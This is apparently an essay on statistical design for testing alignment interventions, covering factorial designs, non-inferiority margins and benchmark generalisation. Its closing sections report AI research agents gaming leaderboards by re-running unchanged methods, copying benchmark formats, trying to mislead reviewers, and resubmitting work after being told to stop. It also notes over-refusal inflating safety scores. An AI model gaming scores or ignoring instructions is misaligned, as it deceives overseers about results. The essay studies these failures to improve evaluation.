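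Estimating an interaction takes four averages, rather than the two in a simple difference, and each average covers fewer responses. In the eight-cell design, pooling over C leaves 3,000 responses for each combination of A and B, so the standard error is √(4 × 2,100/3,000), or 1.67 points, twice that of a main effect. The minimum detectable interaction is 4.7 points, versus 2.3 for a main effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect therefore takes 16 times as many responses as detecting the main effect with the same power.

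*SameFact* (2026) shows the doubling in practice. It crossed two interface features, the framing and the choice offered, and measured how strongly six models' first actions responded to the same safety facts. For one Qwen model, the 95% intervals were just under 5 points wide for each main effect and 9.3 points wide for the interaction.

Few studies are large enough to measure modest interactions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training raised errors by an additional 3.4 points when users stated false beliefs, but that estimate came from about 440,000 responses. The eight-cell design would detect an interaction of that size about half the time. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) crossed three ways of organising a group of AI agents with two alignment prompts, using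 only 25 runs per cell in its main experiment. A design of that size can reliably detect an interaction between the two prompts and any two of the organisations only if it is at least about 1.1 SDs, which is very large.

### Running a fraction of the combinations

A *fractional factorial* tests a balanced selection of the cells. With three components, the team could run four cells: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. Each cell gets 3,000 responses, so a main effect still compares 6,000 responses with 6,000 and has a standard error of 0.84 points. The number of training runs falls from eight to four.

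This design makes some effects impossible to separate. To estimate A, the team averages "A alone" with "all three" and subtracts the average of "B alone" and "C alone". B and C appear together only in the first average, so half of any interaction between them ends up in the estimate for A. If A truly lowers the failure rate by 3 points, and B and C together lower it by 4 points less than the sum of their separate effects, A will appear to lower it by only 1. Collecting more responses would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

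Statisticians call this *aliasing* and grade designs by their *resolution*, written in Roman numerals. The four-cell design has resolution III because it mixes main effects, which involve one component, with two-way interactions, which involve two (1 + 2 = 3). According to *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025), a resolution V design is suitable when interactions involve no more than two components. It separates all main effects and two-way interactions from one another, but mixes main effects with four-way interactions and two-way interactions with three-way ones.

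*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a resolution V design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. The study covered 16 of the 32 combinations, with two seeds each, and measured the models' prediction error on held-out text. Adding one of the changes, a gate in the attention layers, to the baseline alone lowered the error by 0.019, about as much as extra normalisation, another of the changes, lowered it on average. Across the 16 combinations, however, the gate had almost no average effect. A team that tested each change alone would probably have adopted it. But the average doesn't show that removing the gate would improve the full combination, because the study didn't test the other four changes together without it.

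Sengupta's repeat runs also turned out to be necessary. With one run in each of 16 cells, the model of main effects and two-way interactions has as many unknowns as there are results, which leaves no data for estimating the noise. Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were zero. The repeats showed that this estimate was about six times too high, because many of the effects were real. The repeats also revealed a fourth useful change and several small interactions that Sengupta had first treated as noise.

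A team that only wants a screen can run a much smaller fraction of the combinations. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 possible prompt components, using three at a time, and ran 21 of the 455 possible combinations. A design this sparse can suggest which components matter, but it can't separate their interactions.

### A warning from economics

A main effect can mislead readers who take it for a component's effect on its own. Suppose A does nothing alone but makes B 4 points more effective. The main effect of A is a 2-point reduction in sycophancy, which will be significant about two thirds of the time in the eight-cell design. A team that reports "A reduces sycophancy" will be wrong about any model that doesn't have B.

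In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) found that 19 of 27 factorial field experiments published in the five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017 left interactions out of their main analysis. When they reanalysed the 15 that had public data and included the interactions, 29 of 55 significant results lost significance, and about a quarter of the estimates changed sign.

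Part of that loss comes from lower precision. In a balanced experiment with two components, estimating the effect of one component alone raises its standard error by about 40%, so some real effects would lose significance too. The reanalysis therefore shows how much the published claims depended on assuming no interactions, but not that they were false.

Muralidharan and colleagues warn against testing the interaction first and ignoring it if it isn't significant, as many researchers do, because most experiments are too small for the test to be informative. In the example above, the team would miss the interaction and still credit A with an effect about 22% of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest leaving the combined cells empty if the effects of single components matter most, which gives the design with three single changes and a control. The table compares the two designs at 12,000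 responses.

| Quantity | Standard error with eight cells | With three single changes and a control |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a component averaged over the others | 0.84 points | Not measured |
| Effect of a component alone | 1.67 | 1.18 points |
| Interaction between two components | 1.67 | Not measured |

The economist Berk Özler replies in *(What) Should you do (with) experiments with factorial designs?* (Development Impact) that the average effect is sometimes the one researchers want. His example is an experiment on contraceptive counselling that also varied the price. Since nobody knew the best price, the effect of counselling averaged over all the prices was as useful as its effect at the existing price. He agrees that nobody should test an interaction and then drop it. Researchers can instead keep the interaction and code each component as −½ when it is off and +½ when it is on.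 The coefficient for A then gives its average effect, and the interaction is still estimated.

An alignment team's choice depends on what it will deploy. A team that plans to add one change to the current model needs the effect of that change alone, while the averages are more useful to a team assembling a package. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)* describes a framework that uses factorials to decide which parts of a treatment to keep. Muralidharan and colleagues also accept factorials for finding promising interventions to test further, which is how a team would use them in a screen.

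Another limit of testing one change at a time is that the results apply only to the baseline the team chose. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varied the pressures on an AI agent one at a time from two baselines and found that the effects depended on the baseline. An alignment team's baseline changes whenever it adopts a fix, so its earlier results may no longer apply.

### Interactions between safety measures

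Measured interactions between safety interventions range from negligible to larger than the main effects. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) tested two ways of reducing sycophancy by altering a model's internal activations, one based on the prompt and one on the response. On 300 questions, the prompt-based method alone closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, and the response-based method alone closed 21.0%. Together they closed 74.9%, close to the sum of 75.5%.

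In *SameFact*, by contrast, the interactions ranged in size from 12 to 28 points. For the Mistral model, changing the choice on offer raised the measured sensitivity by about 10 points under one framing and lowered it by 18 under the other. The main effect was a fall of 4 points, which is not close to the change under either framing.

Whether two interventions interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. If the failure rate starts at 30% and A and B each remove a third of the remaining failures, B lowers the rate by 10 percentage points alone but by 6.7 alongside A. That is an interaction of 3.3 points, although B's proportional effect is the same. *Steering clear of experimental economics hazards*, a guide to experiments, warns that an interaction in a yes-or-no outcome can be significant under one statistical model and not under another. A team should decide in advance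 whether it cares about percentage-point or proportional reductions in failures.

Order matters too when the components are successive stages of training. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models with pairs of safety, privacy and fairness defences, applying one defence after the other. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defence worked on its own target but weakened the first. This count is hard to interpret, because it includes any increase in risk, however small, and each pair had only one training run. More consistently, adversarial safety training reversed 19% to 72% of the gain from earlier fairness training, in all six models and with both fairness methods. An ordinary factorial design has only one cell for "both on", so a team that trains in stages must fix the order or test both orders.

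### One control for many arms

If the components can't be combined, the team can still save responses by comparing all its interventions with the same control. That control deserves a larger sample, because its noise affects every comparison. The best size follows from what k extra responses can do. Given to the control, which has n₀ responses, they reduce the variance of every effect by about k × 2,100/n₀². Shared out at one per intervention, they reduce it by 2,100/n². The two are equal when:

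**control responses = √k × responses per intervention**

GraphPad, a statistics software company, attributes this rule to Charles Dunnett, who devised Dunnett's test. With 20 interventions and 12,000 responses, the control gets about 2,190 responses and each intervention 490, whereas an equal split would give every arm 571. The standard error of each effect falls from 2.7 points to 2.3, which an equal split would need 40% more responses to match. *Unequal sample sizes according to the square-root allocation rule* (2021) finds that the rule gives substantially more power than equal groups in many situations, and that calculating the exact optimum often adds very little.

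With two interventions, the control should get about 41% of the responses. *Experiments with one control and k treatments have highest power* describes a biological screen with 49 treatments, for which the control group should be seven times as large as each treatment group. That would put about 2,000 of the screen's 16,000 cells in the control group and about 286 in each treatment group.

The larger control makes comparisons between interventions slightly less precise. With 490 responses each, the difference between two interventions has a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 2.7. The rule is therefore more useful to a team that wants to know which interventions beat the current model than to one that only wants to rank them. If the control is a training method, the rule also applies to the number of times it is trained. With 20 methods trained once each, training the control four times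 reduces the run noise in each effect from 4.2 points to 3.4.

The calculation changes when all arms answer the same items. Assume again that items account for a third of the variance, and that item difficulty has a correlation of 0.9 between arms. With 571 shared items, pairing alone lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. Extra control responses then help most as repeats on the shared items, because an item that only the control has answered can't be paired. If each intervention answers 500 items once and the control answers the same 500 four times, the standard error is 1.9 points, because the repeats average out the randomness in the control's answers. If a test has no such randomness, as when the team uses the model's probability for a one-word answer, repeats add nothing and the control needs no more responses than any other arm.

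### Blocking, order, blinding and a common protocol

*Blocking* means comparing arms within groups of similar units, so that differences between the groups cancel. Medical researchers might block by hospital. In a language model evaluation, each item can serve as a block, as it does in pairing. In the eight-cell factorial, giving every cell the same 1,500 items lowers the standard error of a main effect from 0.84 to 0.70 points.

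A team can also balance its item set by type. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) built 3,298 sycophancy tests by crossing five subjects, seven kinds of pressure, two levels of stakes and three levels of user openness. Each of the 210 combinations has 14 to 16 tests. A team that divides such a set among several training runs should give each run the same mix of types.

Training seeds can serve as blocks too. Sengupta gave all configurations with the same seed identical batches of training data, so a lucky batch order would tend to help them all. Comparing methods within a seed cancels this noise only if a seed that suits one method also suits the others, and a team can't assume that for sycophancy.

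A company may update a hosted model or grader without notice. If the team tests the control on Monday and the interventions on Friday, it can mistake the effect of such an update for the effect of an intervention. To avoid this, it should send each item to all the arms in random order and mix the arms in every grading batch. Order also matters within a prompt. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025) randomised the order in which code appeared because models are sensitive to it. The team should also randomise the order of the answers when a grader compares two side by side.

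Graders should not know which arm produced an answer. In their study of prompts labeled as safety evaluations, Burnat and Davidson removed the label before grading, so the grader saw only the task and the response. Blinding can't be complete, because the response may reveal its source. For example, its length may differ between arms. One of their models averaged 433 tokens per answer before its final training and 31 after. A team should at least remove system prompts and arm names, then check whether the grader favors long answers.

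A shared protocol keeps everything except the intervention the same across arms, as in megastudies. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which measures the drawbacks of defences for AI agents with memory, held the model, memory system, questions, answer prompt and judge fixed and changed only the defence. When the study combined all four defences, one of them lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The crash made the fault obvious, but a silent failure could have been mistaken for a real result. Teams that test combinations should confirm that every component works in every cell.

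The grader's exact instructions belong in the protocol. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the grader's prompt, while keeping its type the same, moved the measured rate of harmful answers by 10.8 points on average. Changing the type of prompt moved it by only 2 to 3 points.

The control should also differ from an intervention only in the part under test. A system prompt might change behaviour just by adding text, so a fair control may need a neutral prompt of similar length. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code models were the equivalent control for training. Neutral text can be hard to find. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of sycophancy in African languages, found that the instruction "verify independently" had an effect of its own and interacted strongly with how assertively the user spoke. It therefore could not serve as a neutral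 control.

### Where models differ from human subjects

A model normally starts every conversation afresh, so the team can put the same item to every arm with no carry-over from one answer to the next. A frozen control can also be tested again months later without having changed. Most clinical trials give each person a single treatment, because a patient who has taken one drug can't go back to being untreated. Carry-over does occur in agents with memory, which is why *The Price of Safety* gave each run separate storage. It also occurs between successive training stages, as the conflicts between defences show.

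The corresponding weakness is that teams reuse their items. A new clinical trial recruits new patients, but a team may test this month's interventions on the same 1,000 prompts as last month's. If the team reads the 300 prompts on which the model fails and writes a rule that fixes 50 of them, the measured failure rate falls by 5 percentage points, even if the rule helps with no other prompt. Collecting new responses to the same prompts would not expose the problem. Sengupta used the same validation text for tuning and the final comparison, acknowledges this milder version of the problem, and describes the findings as development results. The items set aside for confirmation should come from different sources, and nobody should look at them before the confirmation test. They become less like fresh data each time their results influence a new design, so the team also needs a way to replace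 them.

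## Reserving budget for side effects and generalisation

An intervention can lower the sycophancy score and still make the model worse. Training a model to resist pressure may also make it ignore reasonable requests, and a model that refuses more often looks safer on many tests of harmful behaviour. The team therefore needs to test separately for reduced sycophancy and for damage elsewhere, and to check whether the improvement holds on prompts unlike those in its own test.

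A safety test without a capability test can mislead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that automated safety judgments become unreliable when a fine-tuned model's answers lose coherence. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a possible case. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a small Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests but also with fewer ordinary ones, so the apparent safety gain may have been a sign that the model was breaking down.

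One side-effect test can't replace another. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) examined quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Deception, refusal of unsafe requests and instruction-following got worse independently of one another. Even two tests of instruction-following gave different results. The model still did well on explicit, carefully written instructions but did worse on vague requests from real users.

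### Why "no significant drop" proves little

Suppose the team measures helpfulness as the share of ordinary requests that a model handles properly, and the control handles 70%. The variance of a response is 0.21, as in the sycophancy test. With 200 responses per arm, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, so a measured drop must exceed 9.0 points to be significant. The team would miss a true 5-point drop about 80% of the time. If it measured a 5-point drop, the 95% interval would run from a 14-point loss to a 4-point gain.

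A rule that passes any intervention that shows no statistically significant drop also rewards small tests. A team that graded 20 responses per arm would almost never find a significant drop, and could truthfully report that every intervention had passed.

### The non-inferiority test

Clinical researchers avoid this problem with a *non-inferiority test*, which requires evidence that a new treatment isn't much worse than the old one. Before the test, the team chooses a *margin*, the largest loss it would tolerate. It then calculates the 95% interval for the intervention's score minus the control's. The intervention passes only if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from −2 to +4 passes and one from −5 to +5 doesn't. A team worried only about damage doesn't need an *equivalence test*, which also requires the interval to exclude gains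 larger than the margin.

If the intervention truly does no harm, the team will want it to pass 80% of the time. That requires a margin of 2.8 standard errors, by the same reasoning as for the minimum detectable effect:

**responses per arm = 2 × variance of one response × (2.8/margin)²**

For a 3-point margin, this gives 2 × 2,100 × (2.8/3)², or about 3,700 responses per arm. Testing one intervention and a control for one side effect would use about 7,300 of the team's 12,000 responses. If the intervention actually lowers helpfulness by 1 point, which the team would accept, only 2 points separate that loss from the margin, and the test needs about 8,200 responses per arm.

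Giving both arms the same items reduces the number of items needed for a given precision, because only items on which the arms differ add noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, call the share of such items the flip rate. When two models are equally accurate, the variance of the measured difference is the flip rate divided by the number of items. With a flip rate of 10% and an accuracy of 50%, a team that ignored the pairing would overstate its standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

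| Margin | Responses per arm, different items | Shared items, 29% flip rate | Shared items, 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,200 | 5,800 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 3,700 | 2,600 | 870 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 920 | 310 |
| 10 points | 330 | 230 | 80 |

The 29% flip rate follows from the earlier assumptions of one random response per item and a correlation of 0.9 in item difficulty. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as typical for models altered only to run more efficiently. An intervention meant to change behaviour may flip more answers, so the team should first estimate the rate from a small sample.

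*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly calculates how many questions are needed to show that a compressed model is equivalent to the original within 2 points. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, needs 2,164, while the harder science test GPQA needs only 749. These are minimums because they assume that compression causes no loss.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing items that are unlikely to flip, and tested a way of cutting one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative items. A team that does this must restate its margin, because if half the items never flip, dropping them turns a 3-point loss on the full test into a 6-point loss on the rest.

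### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how the model will be used. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, instead of choosing a round number. For example, a team might ask how much helpfulness its users would give up for a 5-point fall in sycophancy.

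It should also fix the margin before seeing the data, since almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, adopted a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after its results were known. All five comparisons passed, even with intervals widened to account for multiple comparisons, but the paper treats the finding as exploratory.

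A team that has not set an equivalence margin can still report how large a loss its data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for its null results. One replication, with 33 observations, could rule out only differences of 0.43 standard deviations or more, so the paper calls it inconclusive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, labels results "no difference detected" when they are neither significant nor inside the margin, and never counts them as equivalence.

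A large test can find a loss that is both statistically significant and acceptable. If the interval for helpfulness runs from a 0.5-point loss to a 1.5-point loss, the intervention reduces helpfulness but still passes when the margin allows a loss of up to 3 points.

### A capability check that passed 10-point drops

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen and colleagues checked every training method for lost capability. They used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K (grade-school maths) and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

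The study reports one method for each of ten alignment failures, and all ten methods passed the capability check. However, IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Maths scores also fell by 10 points for one method, while general knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight. Chen and colleagues explain that the check misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, so it can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

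The insensitivity comes partly from the sample size and partly from the rule that the 95% intervals must not overlap. At a pass rate of 70%, a score based on 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.2 points. The intervals for two such scores stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.92 standard errors, or 12.7 points, whereas a difference of 9.0 points is significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. The rule therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level, and a method that truly lowers the score by 10 points would pass about 70% of the time.

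A paired test would probably have detected the five large drops. The smallest of these, 9.5 points, is a net loss of 19 prompts out of 200. It is significant at the 5% level unless more than about 90 prompts changed result, and a model and its fine-tuned version are unlikely to differ on that many prompts. All ten scores fell, which would happen about once in a thousand times if training had no effect on instruction-following and the scores were independent. The true probability is higher because the methods share five base models and the same 200 prompts, but the drops are still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

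A non-inferiority test wouldn't have worked at these sample sizes, because with a 3-point margin and 200 prompts, a harmless method would pass only about one time in ten. Chen and colleagues kept the tests small so they could run them on every method within minutes. They could have used these quick tests for the search and then run a larger non-inferiority test on the ten methods they reported.

Requiring a method to pass several tests lowers power. For a harmless method to pass three independent tests 80% of the time, each test needs about 50% more responses than it would if it were the only test.

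### Tuning on a single benchmark

The intended improvement can also fail to carry over between tests. Chen and colleagues normally scored each method on three to five benchmarks for the same failure. To see whether using several mattered, they ran one search with a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user.

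The best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so it made the model worse on one and barely helped on the other. The paper discusses only these results, but its chart also shows 69.4% on InjecAgent, a test with tool-using agents. The method therefore generalised to one of three unseen benchmarks, and no one could have predicted which one from its score on the original benchmark.

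In the larger jailbreak experiment, three groups of AI researchers trained the same small model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each group optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The groups' typical best methods closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on their respective benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues tested each group's winning method on three scores it hadn't been optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

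According to the online version of the study, one of the three scores Chen and colleagues averaged is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. A method that resisted unseen jailbreaks but refused more harmless requests could therefore average zero. For each winner, one score rose and two fell, so the improvement didn't carry over reliably, though some of it may have.

Optimising for one benchmark also encouraged refusal. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. Among methods tuned on HarmBench, the rejected ones had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

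### Benchmarks as a sample of possible tests

Items from one benchmark usually share a format, a source and a grader, so a benchmark is a cluster like the ones described earlier. Ten times as many items from Open Prompt Injection would have made the 70.9% estimate more precise but provided no information about other kinds of attack.

A team that wants to claim a general reduction in sycophancy can treat its benchmarks as a sample from all the tests someone might reasonably write, so that variation between benchmarks counts as noise. In the prompt-injection experiment, the method closed an average of 20% of the gap on the three unseen benchmarks, with an SD of 43 points. The 95% interval for the average over all such tests is −88% to 128%. Since no method can close more than 100% of the gap, three results that vary this much give almost no information about that average.

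The benchmark a team used to tune its method doesn't belong in this sample, because the team chose the method for doing well on it. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure out of the search, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. This is good evidence of some generalisation, but one unseen benchmark per failure can't show how much the improvement varies from one benchmark to another.

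### More items or more benchmarks

Suppose the team tests an intervention and a control on B benchmarks with m shared items each. The variance of the average effect is:

**variance = (benchmark² + item²/m)/B**

"Benchmark" is the SD of the true effect across benchmarks, and "item" is the SD of the difference between the arms on one shared item, about 54 points in the running example. The formula has the same form as the one for training runs, so the best division does too:

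**best items per benchmark = √(cost of adding a benchmark/cost of an item) × (item SD/benchmark SD)**

Suppose finding, checking and setting up a benchmark uses as much of the budget as 500 responses, and the effect varies between benchmarks with an SD of 5 points. Each shared item takes two responses, one for each arm. The best number of items per benchmark is then √250 × 54/5, or about 170. The table shows the results of dividing a budget of 6,000 responses in different ways.

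| Benchmarks | Shared items on each | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,750 | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 750 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 179 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.9 |

With only one benchmark, almost all the error comes from the choice of benchmark, but with ten, setup takes most of the money and leaves too little for items. The best number of items per benchmark would be about 430 if the standard deviation between benchmarks were 2 points, and about 85 if it were 10 points.

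The rule assumes that the benchmarks are independent, equally relevant and equally expensive, and that the team wants to know the average effect. Public benchmarks are not a random sample, and several may reuse the same prompts. Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only if it differed from the others in subject, construction, grading or style of interaction, which makes the set more independent. If benchmarks are already set up, adding one is nearly free, and the team should use every suitable one it can find.

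The rule doesn't apply to side effects, because better maths doesn't make up for worse instruction-following. Each important behaviour therefore needs its own test and margin.

### What a combined score rewards

A team that tests on several benchmarks often combines the results into one number for ranking. With an ordinary average, a large gain on one benchmark can offset failures on the others. The prompt-injection method above would close an average of 20% of the gap across the benchmark it optimised and the two it failed on, the same as a method that closed 20% on each of the three.

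Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies the k results together and takes the kth root. If any result is zero or negative, the score is zero, so the prompt-injection method would have scored zero. The geometric mean favors broad improvements, but it is very sensitive to noise near zero. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and has no effect on a third, noise that raises the third result to 5% raises the score from 0% to 20%. A team using a geometric mean should therefore put more items on the benchmark where the method scores lowest.

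In separate experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues scored each method on ten kinds of failure at once. The geometric mean alone no longer worked, because the models already behaved well on most of the ten and a single unchanged result would have made the whole score zero. They instead took the geometric mean of the results that improved and multiplied it by the share of the ten that had improved. This score doesn't distinguish a failure that got worse from one that didn't change. Improving nine by 30% while making the tenth much worse would score 27, more than the 25 for improving all ten by 25%, so they also rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse.

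They also rejected methods that significantly increased refusal of harmless requests. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0 and refused much more. The accepted method's refusal rating was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, above the limit of 1.024, and it passed only because its interval extended down to that limit. A difference this small hardly matters to users, but a search that keeps the top scorer among hundreds will tend to select methods that use up whatever margin a check allows.

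### Other models and languages

An intervention's side effects can depend on the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared public fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models with the originals. On a test of excessive refusal, the Llama versions scored 2.6 points better on average, while every Qwen version scored worse, by an average of 20.1 points. Different developers made these versions for different purposes, so the gap may partly reflect how they were trained.

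Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents in different languages and instructed some of the agents to behave well. As he instructed more agents, harmful group behaviour fell by 1.8 SDs in English but rose by 0.8 SDs in Japanese. Only the English effect held in all three model families he tested. The Japanese result was just moderately significant (p = 0.038) and depends on Fukui's own index of group behaviour, so it is a reason to test other languages but not a reliable estimate of the harm to expect.

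More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues applied their methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, in four cases from a different family, and the gains on the unseen benchmarks persisted. A team that recommends a method to others needs to test it across models, though a team that will deploy its intervention on only one model doesn't. Two or three models provide as little information about the variation between models as three benchmarks do about the variation between tests.

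### A reserve of 4,000 responses

The team doesn't have enough responses to rule out a 3-point loss for each of eleven interventions, so it should save its side-effect tests for the one it wants to adopt. It could set aside about a third of the 12,000 responses for these tests. Of these, 1,840 would test helpfulness on 920 shared items with a 5-point margin, and 2,000 would test ten other behaviours on 100 shared items each. The 100-item tests would detect a 20-point drop about 96% of the time but a 10-point drop less than half the time. They would also raise at least one false alarm for about a fifth of harmless interventions, so the team should follow up a bad result with a larger test before rejecting the intervention.

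If the intervention is a training method, evaluators should divide the items among several training runs, because side effects vary with the seed too. The 4,000 responses for confirming the effect on sycophancy can come from several benchmarks instead of one, which adds only setup work.

This leaves 4,000 responses for the search instead of 8,000. If the team split them equally among about 12 interventions, the one it chose would be on average 2.0 points better than the typical candidate, compared with 2.5 points from the larger search. The reserve therefore reduces the expected improvement in sycophancy by about half a point. Five of the ten methods in Chen and colleagues' study lost 9.5 points or more on instruction-following, so it is worth giving up half a point for a good chance of noticing such a loss.

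## A broad search examined: 1,601 alignment methods tested by AI researchers

In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods and test each one roughly, spending most of the budget on breadth. The results show how much a broad search can find and how far a team can trust the winning method's score.

### How the agents spent the budget

For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, wrote a description of a method, and used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, so they could build on one another's work. A monitor read their code and blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

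Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks, which had about 200 items on average. Its score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed on each benchmark.

| Alignment failure | Methods | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the real goal) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% |
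| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

Chen and colleagues give the total as 1,601 methods, but the counts on their chart, shown here, add up to 1,660. They don't explain the difference.

The 1,601 training runs, at 30 minutes each, take about 800 GPU-hours, or $2,000 at the price used earlier. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, so a five-agent search costs up to $960, or about $6 per method. Inventing a method therefore costs up to five times as much as one training run.

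### Separate tests for tuning, choosing and confirming

The agents saw their scores on the tuning benchmarks but never the test items. Each failure also had a *held-out* benchmark, which was hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues used it to choose one of the top three methods on each leaderboard for further testing. The final test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues did not use these final Petri scores to select anything, so they are free of the winner's curse.

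Choosing a method by its score on the held-out benchmark inflates that score slightly. If three methods each have a true failure rate of 30% and are tested on 200 items, the best of their scores will be about 3 points too favorable on average. The held-out score of the method that ranked first on the tuning benchmarks doesn't have this bias, because that ranking didn't use the held-out benchmark.

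Some held-out benchmarks tested generalisation more strictly than others. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection used agents with tools, which the tuning benchmarks did not. The one for power seeking used new games from one of the tuning benchmarks, so success on it is weaker evidence that the method generalises.

### What the breadth bought

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect and the tests were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The methods chosen for further testing also did better than the untrained models in Petri audits for almost every failure and conversation length. The tests on larger models needed new training runs, so a lucky seed in the original run can't explain those gains.

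The sizes of the winning scores are less certain. Chen and colleagues say that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. As a rough estimate of the bias, suppose a method raises the score on four benchmarks from 50% to 75%, closing half the gap on each. With 200 items per benchmark, the combined score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points of the gap. If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner would appear about 8 points better than it is. If their true scores had an SD of 10 points, the bias would be only 2 or 3 points, because more of the winner's lead would come from real quality. Variation between training seeds would increase both figures, but the bias is still small compared with most of the gains in the table.

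The number of methods overstates the variety of ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The earlier calculation for near-duplicates therefore applies here.

Later attempts also added less than early ones. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a search. In a separate week-long search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted 227 models, and none of the last 112 improved on the best score.

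The best score so far can never fall, so its rise doesn't prove that the agents were learning. If 160 methods were equally good and their scores were noisy, the leader's apparent advantage over the average would also reach about 80% of its final size after 40 attempts. The held-out and Petri results are better evidence of progress because they don't depend on the highest tuning score.

### Re-running a method for a luckier score

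A second monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it for 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap between the categories. None of the 39 methods became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

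With the 3-point standard error calculated above, the best of ten runs would score almost 5 points too high on average. But repeating a test is also the standard way to measure a method more precisely. The re-runs were harmful because the leaderboard rewarded the highest score. If it had averaged all the scores for an unchanged method, repeating a test would only have given an agent a better estimate.

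Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, provides independent evidence that agents exploit noise. Its *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three of its own automated research projects. In one, an agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions of its work. The competition counted only each agent's best result, and the agent said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. The researcher in charge missed this behaviour and reported that the run went well.

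In another of these projects, an AI judge scored the same text at both 5.75 and 3.0. All the agents began resubmitting unchanged work and continued after the researchers told them to stop. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the project with a different Claude model. These projects don't replicate the August study because their agents worked on different tasks, but they suggest that its 2.4% rate of detected cheating may not apply elsewhere, especially where the score is noisier.

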